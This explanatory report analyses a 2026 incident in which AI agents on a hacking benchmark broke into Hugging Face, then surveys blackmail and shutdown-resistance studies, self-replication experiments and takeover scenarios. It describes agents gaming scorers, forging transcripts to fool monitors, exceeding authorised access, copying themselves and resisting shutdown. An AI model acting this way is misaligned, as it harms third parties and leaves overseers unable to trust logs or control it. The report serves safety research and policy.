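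On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

### How many agents, and how much damage

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the experimental model. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that the public could already use, though in a configuration with fewer safeguards.

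Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from the agents' logs, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging system. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

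Fortune reported that Hugging Face was not the only company affected. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that the agents entered with exposed credentials. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. At OpenAI, they reached stored cloud secrets but no customer data.

The losses were small for such a deep intrusion, partly because of Hugging Face's defences and partly because the agents were looking for something narrow. A large share of the agents also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why, so it is unclear how far they would have gone.

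### What the agents wanted

Each agent in ExploitGym was told to get its flag through one specified weakness in a target program. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs, by accident, make this impossible. An agent given one of these tasks could give up or cheat.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But some of them had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. They spent most of the next few days trying to fool that scorer. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, while others tried to alter the record of their own actions or tamper with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal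 how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so an agent could have handed in its flag on the first night and received full marks.

OpenAI's first statement and Hugging Face's timeline both described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. METR, which had the transcripts, concluded that beating the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing the answers. It used AI models to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

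| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

"Stealing the answers" describes only some of these agents' motives. About 60% were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the top two rows overlap because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

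The third row is relevant to instrumental convergence because two-thirds of the agents sought access and credentials in general. OpenAI likewise found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. These findings are evidence for a pattern that had rested mostly on theory, although the agents' final goal was still a test score.

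The agents also knew they were out of bounds. METR found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

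### Concealment

The agents put a lot of work into hiding things, mostly from software. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. The clearest exceptions were a few malicious submissions to Hugging Face that the agents described blandly, for example as routine diagnostics.

The agents' most striking success was a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had. All of these were small, obvious trials, though METR may have missed subtler ones. Agents that had already seen their flag by cheating also aimed to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. METR saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

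OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. That seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. This matters for containment because a monitor that relies on altered transcripts can miss what an AI did.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

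OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. To find their origins, OpenAI searched training records with AI monitors that read the models' written reasoning.

The clearest example of reward hacking involved an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original and received a high reward, so training reinforced the trick. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over a training run that contributed to the experimental model. The theory of reward hacking describes this process, and here it happened in a leading company's own training. The agents' focus on the scorer resembles the sensitivity to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured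 in OpenAI's o3.

The most quantitative evidence concerns persistence. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. Both findings suggest that the agents tried ordinary methods first and went further beyond what they were allowed to do as those ran out. If so, it will be hard to predict an agent's conduct from how it handles easy tasks.

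OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training in which models learn to share work through an official tool. It believes the habit carried over to agents without that tool. Serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply during training, while the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat. In the fourth pattern, which appeared once the board was busy, agents sometimes dropped their qualms because another agent told them to go ahead.

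This is OpenAI's account of its own training, and nobody outside the company has checked it. It is plausible partly because it reflects badly on the company. Rising rates in one training run are not enough to establish that these habits caused the break-in, and OpenAI says only that the habits may have contributed.

### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, so they examined about one week. The scope excluded the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and how the behaviour arose in training. METR was also not asked to judge whether the agents would have done something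 worse in other circumstances.

Within those limits, METR estimates that its roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board that week. Nobody could read them all, since many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. It did not notice any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

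OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, but METR says the text notes every redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some drafting decisions. The counts of agents and messages are probably reliable. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans deserves more caution because it depends on AI assistants noticing subtle deception by other AIs.

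### Did the agents go rogue?

The break-in meets all three tests of rogue conduct. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack only a specified target through a specified weakness, and it had no authority to let them into another company's servers. The agents acted purposefully, working at the problem for days and looking for new routes when old ones failed. OpenAI would have stopped them, since it began shutting down the evaluation soon after it traced the alert of 19 July.

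The weeks before that are harder to classify. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were using the store as a message board, and they let the run continue. But the test is how an accurately informed operator would have reacted, and OpenAI says that the people in charge of the response in early July had not understood what the messages meant. It now thinks some early signals should have led to action sooner. So using the board probably counts as rogue too, although the first note, a request for a missing file, was very mild.

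As in other cases of cheating, the agents' methods were more clearly rogue than their goals. The exception was agents that moved from their own tasks to gathering access for the group, which no human had asked for in any form.

### A warning shot, a leaky test or too much zeal?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats it as a warning. Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

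Security specialists were often less impressed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever executes code. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

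Hutchins has a point about incentives, because a company that sells AI can benefit from reports that its AI is formidable. But Hugging Face described an autonomous attack of this kind before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, so the main claim does not depend on OpenAI's word.

There is also plenty of evidence that the test was badly isolated. Agents that were supposed to be separate shared a store and, at first, a login to it, and staff overlooked at least two early signs of trouble. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software ordinary customers get. Better isolation would very likely have prevented this incident, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do. They spent days looking for a way out, which ordinary untrusted software does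 not do.

On a third reading, the agents pursued their assignment too hard. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, which is close to Alan Woodward's view of the incident. This reading fits the evidence on motive best, and it implies that an agent can be dangerous without a grand ambition. The agents knowingly crossed a legal boundary when they broke into a company, and they did so because of a mistaken belief about how a test was scored. They already had the answer that would have passed it.

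The incident only partly supports the "warning shot" reading as a forecast. It is strong evidence that current agents can run a large intrusion without human direction and that many will join one they recognise as wrong. But hardly any of their recorded reasoning was about lasting power, so the incident is weak evidence that they want it.

### Other incidents

OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face before the July break-in. On 26 May, in an unrelated research run, agents found six exposed user credentials there and used them to set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR also notes reports of such boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

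In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is at least as worrying as the breach, because people cannot contain an agent they do not know about.

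By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. The number is hard to interpret because it covers only the cases OpenAI found and chose to publish, and there is no matching figure for how many runs went well. A company that looks harder will also find more cases, so a short list from a competitor doesn't prove that its agents behave better.

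### Invented scenarios

The total number of real-world cases is unknown, but researchers can build a situation in which a model could misbehave, run it many times and count how often it does. Two studies from 2025 made this approach famous. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Critics objected that the set-up made blackmail almost inevitable, because it presented the affair alongside the shutdown plan and left the model few other ways to keep working. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios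 were artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. Even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

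The main criticism was that the instructions conflicted. The model had been told to finish the problems and might reasonably have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment with an added instruction that shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. Palisade later found that some other models still resisted despite explicit instructions, at rates that varied widely with the wording. The experiment is therefore better evidence of excessive persistence at a task than of self-preservation. Since the Hugging Face incident, that persistence looks like a more serious problem than it did in 2025.

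### When the model suspects a test

More recent results look much better. In November 2026, Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether it would use credentials or files from outside the sandbox, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July. According to Help Net Security, it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

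But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

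The two figures come from different tests, so they can't properly be combined, but a hypothetical example shows how much suspicion could matter. If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, an overall misbehavior rate of 3.1% would mean that it misbehaved in about 78% of the rest. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in those remaining scenarios would be 3.1%. An operator would want to treat these two models very differently, but the overall rate doesn't distinguish between them.

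Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, and a model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is. Still, a low rate of misbehaviour is now much weaker evidence of good character than it would be if the model took its surroundings at face value. A high rate is still informative, because it at least shows that the model is capable of misbehaving, even when it may be under observation.

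An agent that recognises a test may still misbehave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, but they believed that it scored hacking and acted accordingly. In an alignment evaluation, the same habit of adjusting to the expected scoring would lead them to behave well.

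## Could a rogue AI survive without its operators?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face never had to support themselves. OpenAI paid for the computers they ran on, gave each agent a budget for its task, and could end the run. An AI trying to keep going after its operators decided to stop it would need a running copy of itself, computers it could pay for or steal access to, and ways to hide and resist removal.

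### Five requirements

A rogue AI could try to survive by copying its own weights. A language model can't normally read them, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent with access to the weights file could copy it and start a new instance. Companies can prevent this by restricting who may open the file. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve any access, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none that outsiders knew of. Even without the file, a rogue agent could start more instances of itself on its developer's machines. It could also download a different model whose weights are public and give that model its instructions, so that its aim would survive even if the original AI did not.

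The computers running an AI must hold its weights in fast memory, which for capable models usually means using specialised chips called GPUs. Most of these chips sit in data centres whose owners can disconnect them. Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized Chinese model with public weights, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The largest models need far more memory. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) puts some of them at more than 5 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Qwen3.5-122B has.

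A rogue AI could pay for computers by working or by fraud, or it could take over other people's machines and accounts. Identity checks and account closures make this harder. AIs have so far done badly at earning money honestly. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. 80,000 Hours reports that it earned nothing in any of four runs.

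A rogue AI would find it difficult to hide because running a model leaves traces, such as a large file transfer, heavy chip use and a bill. But defenders often check these traces late. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion.

Backups are a rogue AI's simplest protection against removal. The agents inside Hugging Face's systems had set up self-restarting programs on 11 machines, and the company had to wipe and rebuild a cluster, according to its technical report as quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

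### Hiding inside the company that built it

A rogue AI that stays in its developer's data centre already has its weights, chips and electricity, so its main problem is avoiding detection. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined this scenario. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it privately how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

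Developers usually limit how much computing power an agent can use, and an agent may try to get more for the fairly mundane reason that it is then more likely to finish its task. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free AI service and used that instead.

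Agents also had opportunities, because they often inherit the permissions of the employee who runs them, including permission to start cloud jobs. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude and found gaps that would let an agent run about one copy of a leading model unwatched. But one unwatched copy can't do much without many further actions, and Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most. METR adds that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can often read the equivalent of those notes.

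The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they had poor judgement about stealth. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Some agents disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

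The arrangement had weaknesses as a way to hold the companies accountable. Any company could redact non-public information or withdraw silently partway through, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to the assessment. The age of the findings is probably a bigger limitation. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters, though OpenAI noticed the same day.

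### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report and then investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks deployments inside AI companies are the most likely to end in a full takeover. Cotra described a possible sequence of events in August 2026 and explained it at length to Patel.

In one scenario, agents at an AI company gain roughly the permissions of an employee and use them to start other agents, perhaps 100 or 10,000, that no human launched or is watching. The company finishes training a new model every few weeks. The hidden agents send each new model instructions for joining them, or tamper with its training data so that it favours them from the start. These more capable recruits then make the group harder to find, for example by misleading the AI assistants that investigators use to read logs. Meanwhile, the company is voluntarily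 handing more of its research to AI, so the group gains influence over later models. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which puts the group in a position to seize physical power.

Cotra's six-month estimate covers only the first step, setting up a covert, lasting deployment. Cotra told Patel that agents might already be able to do this, and that if not, they quite likely would be able to within six months unless security improved dramatically. The six months would end around February 2027. Agents could have this ability without ever using it.

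One objection is that the July agents hardly seemed to think about hiding from people. Cotra answers that they concentrated on the scorer they had read about. If the benchmark's paper had described human reviewers instead, they might have studied the reviewers just as energetically. This is plausible, since the same models can discuss human relationships in some detail, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved and does not let others evaluate it.

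Each recruit might also expose the group. If each one independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting a human, a group of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of staying secret, and a group of 10,000 would have almost none. But Patel points out that copies of one model, given similar prompts, tend to make the same choice, so their decisions aren't independent. None of the agents on OpenAI's message board is known to have alerted anyone. A new model with different training might be less predictable.

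The timing is uncertain too. Patel thinks AI may not take over most AI research until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice, but thinks a hidden group might wait for better models.

The change of aim seems to be the least supported step. The July agents were interested in computing power because they were trying to pass a test. Cotra suggests that a group set up to help other agents cheat could gradually become one that works to keep itself going. The July agents' drift towards group projects is some evidence for this, but it lasted only days, and they made no plan to survive beyond the test.

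### Spreading across outside machines

In 2024 METR described another route, "rogue replication," in which agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. Anthropic's safety policy had already listed autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's policy also tracked it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic later reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

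Models' measured ability to replicate rose over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tests covering the steps of replication: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In the 2025 paper introducing it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the tests in 15 of the 20 groups when given ten attempts at each test. That is a generous standard, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time is more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten independent tries.

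AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete all the steps in sequence without detection. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

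Air and colleagues at Palisade Research have since tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Agent | Working copies, leaving out runs in which it refused | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
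|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The middle column better shows what a rogue AI could do, since a rogue AI would presumably not refuse its own plan. The smaller Qwen model also made a chain of copies across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It did this from a single prompt, without human help, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

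The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software and stored login details that real applications rarely expose, and the researchers told the agents where to find the servers. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, not the speed of copying. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 16 million in a day, but the copies would run out of suitable machines long before then.

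A population of copies can grow despite a low success rate if each copy leaves, on average, more than one working successor before someone removes it. In a later stage of the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of attempts. At that rate, the population would grow if each copy got 20 attempts, leaving an average of 1.2 successors, but would die out if each got ten, leaving 0.6. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar result from a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, released into an isolated test network. Individual break-ins often failed, but there were enough copies to keep trying until one succeeded. The worm used a model small enough for a single GPU. According to CleverHans, the research group's site, infected machines without a GPU sent their reasoning to infected machines that had one.

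In October 2026 Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, though the model was slow. In a separate experiment, it released an AI worm on a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Nolan reports that Anthropic expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and thought that worms built on such models would spread slowly, doubling every few days, but would be hard to eradicate.

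Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the models, that the models had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of an outbreak. Anthropic also tested running on TV boxes and spreading between machines separately, so it never showed a model spreading between real TV boxes. The experiment does weaken the common reassurance that an AI can run only in a data centre.

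Patel suggests that natural selection might favour AIs that can live on poorly secured computers. Selection needs variation, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that an AI that copies its weights file makes a perfect copy. That study produced variation by having tiny models, with at most 1.2 million parameters, write the code and training material for their own offspring. The notes that copies leave for one another may be an easier source of variation. When small models in Anthropic's experiment left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights.

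All of these agents were instructed to replicate. Evidence that an AI would do so unprompted is weaker and comes from contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

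### What would 1,000 copies cost?

Air and colleagues give 2026 rental prices of $1–2 an hour for one A100, an older Nvidia chip, and $5–8 for two H100s. The figures below are a rough illustration and assume that every copy runs all day on its own chips, with no storage or networking costs. The last row is for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, which would need at least 32 H100s.

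| Model | Cost of one copy per hour | Income each copy needs per day | Income 1,000 copies need per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one A100 | $1–2 | $24–48 | $9–18 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B, on two H100s | $5–8 | $120–192 | $44–70 million |
| Hypothetical leading model, on 32 H100s | $80–128 | $1,920–3,072 | $0.7–1.1 billion |

A skilled freelancer can earn $150 a day, so an agent that could do the same work and get paid for it could afford the middle row. The $5,000 that earned nothing in METR's test would have kept one such copy running for about a month. The bottom row would require the income of a large company. Sharing copies would reduce that cost considerably, because one copy of the weights can serve many agents at once. If each copy served 20 agents, 1,000 agents would need 50 copies, at $35–56 million a year.

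A rogue AI that steals computers pays no rent, but it has to replace the ones their owners reclaim. Suppose 1,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B each occupy one stolen server, and owners reclaim a server after ten days on average. The copies would have to capture 100 new servers a day to maintain their numbers. At the 19% success rate from Palisade's easy targets, that takes about 530 attempts a day, or one attempt per copy every two days. Even if the success rate on real targets were one-tenth as high, each copy would need only about five attempts a day.

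So effort would probably not limit the group. It would still use up 36,500 suitable servers a year, or 365,000 if owners reclaimed them after one day. A suitable server must have enough GPU memory, be reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agents can exploit. Few servers today meet even the first two conditions. Running the largest models would be harder, since each copy would need several powerful servers linked together.

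Some security experts conclude that the most capable systems couldn't survive this way. One of them, Watkins, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources required. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would also attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the ones with GPUs. Cotra suggests that a leading model could stay within the company that developed it and direct smaller public models outside. Those models would be less capable, but they could keep running if the company shut down the leading model.

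### Power, chips and repairs

Even a rogue AI with plenty of stolen servers would depend on people to generate electricity, maintain networks and make chips. No AI runs that supply chain by itself, so a rogue AI that fought or killed those workers might soon be unable to keep running.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also distinguish capability from power, since a very capable system may have little effect on the world if people limit what it can access. On this view, familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and narrow permissions can prevent a rogue AI from accumulating power even if alignment remains unsolved.

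A rogue AI would depend on people for electricity and replacement chips, but it could last much longer without new chips than without power. A server stops at once when it loses electricity, whereas if a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, an AI would still have about half of them after six years. A rogue AI hiding on hijacked servers would also have people maintaining them, since the owners would pay for power and repairs without knowing who was using the machines. Dependence on people is therefore a bigger obstacle for an AI that openly fights humanity than for one that poses as a customer or an employee.

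Such an AI might hire people, deceive them or wait. Hiring requires money and some management skill. According to 80,000 Hours, an AI running a San Francisco shop in an Andon Labs experiment mismanaged the staff rota so badly that the shop closed for three days. Deception is easier to imagine, since an AI can place an order or send instructions without the recipient knowing it is an AI. Waiting takes almost no resources, because weights stored on a disk use no computing power, though someone or something would have to start the copy again.

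AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor with a forecast that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make present judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. If that happens, a rogue might eventually automate power stations and chip factories. Readers who doubt the forecast have little reason to accept the reply. Either way, a rogue would have to survive until the factories were automated, and the present weaknesses of AI agents still matter for that period.

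### Expert estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 governments, gives no single probability for loss of control. It found that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level loss of control would require. It also reported that experts disagree widely, with some considering loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. The report appeared in February 2026, before the Palisade experiments and the Hugging Face attack, so its assessment of current abilities is somewhat dated.

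Surveys provide numbers, but for more distant events. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect this sooner. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, also asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5%. A disaster from uncontrolled AI can't be more likely than one from AI in general, so the answers must depend partly on the wording or on who happened to get which question.

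## How would a rogue AI differ from one that serves a government or a wealthy owner?

Most of a rogue AI's practical problems come from having no owner to act on its behalf. An AI that faithfully carries out a powerful person's harmful aims has someone to rent its chips, pay its electricity bill and hire lawyers if its actions lead to a court case. The person with authority over it approves of what it does, so it isn't rogue, but its victims may be no better off than a rogue AI's.

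| | Rogue AI | A government's AI | A wealthy owner's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goals it serves | Its own, or a distorted version of its operators' | Those of whoever controls the government | The owner's |
| Money and computers | Has to earn or steal them unnoticed | Taxes, state data centres and the power to requisition more | Plentiful, but often rented from companies that can refuse |
| Legal protection | None | Some immunity abroad, and laws it can change at home | Property rights and good lawyers |
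| Need for secrecy | Constant | For particular operations | For anything criminal |
| Who can switch it off | Anyone hosting a copy, if they know it is there | The officials who run it; outsiders only by sabotage or force | The owner, the cloud company or the state |
| Threats and bargains | Uncertain | Can influence its leaders | Can influence its owner |
| Need for living, cooperative people | Until machines can run power stations and chip factories | Yes, though perhaps fewer than before | Yes: staff, customers and courts that protect the owner's property |

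Today the biggest difference is that a rogue AI has to hide. METR found that a rogue deployment of any size couldn't hide from an active investigation inside an AI company. A ministry that runs 10,000 agents doesn't have to hide them from anyone at home. A rogue AI would also have to hide its spending. A thousand copies of a very large model might cost around a billion dollars a year to run, which a large country's defence budget could easily cover but a rogue AI could hardly spend unnoticed.

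The last row of the table matters more in the long run. A dictator normally wants subjects, and an owner wants customers, so both have some reason to keep people alive. A rogue AI has such a reason only while it depends on human labour.

### The same attack on a power grid, three times

Suppose an AI gets into the control software of a regional power grid, opens the breakers at 40 substations and leaves two million people without electricity for two days. In this example, the AI uses the same method whether it is rogue or serves a government or a wealthy owner.

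In the first version, a rogue AI carried out the attack to shut down a data centre where investigators were reading its logs. The trail leads to hijacked computers in nine countries, whose owners knew nothing about it. Evidence that an AI carried out an attack doesn't reveal whose AI it was. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face recognised an autonomous AI in its systems but did not know that it was OpenAI's. Governments might well suspect a hostile state, a problem that the research organisation RAND has explored in exercises. There is nobody to arrest and no obvious party to negotiate with. But hardly anyone has an interest in protecting the attacker. Cloud companies will close its accounts, the owners of the hijacked machines want it gone, and even rival governments may help to stop it.

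In the second version, a ministry ordered the attack to frighten a neighbour before talks about a border. The attack now has a motive, and the order may have been intercepted. The ministry can deny everything or claim that its AI acted alone. The neighbour can threaten sanctions or retaliation, including against the ministry's own grid. The two sides can negotiate because the officials who gave the order can also withdraw it. Cutting off the AI's supplies is much harder, because its chips are in a guarded state building and outsiders would need sabotage or an air strike to disconnect them.

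In the third version, a billionaire ordered it after betting that the grid company's shares would fall. Investigators can follow the trades, prosecutors can threaten prison, and a court can freeze the money and order the cloud company to end the contract. This version is the easiest of the three to stop, unless the government depends on the billionaire's data centres or satellites and is reluctant to investigate closely.

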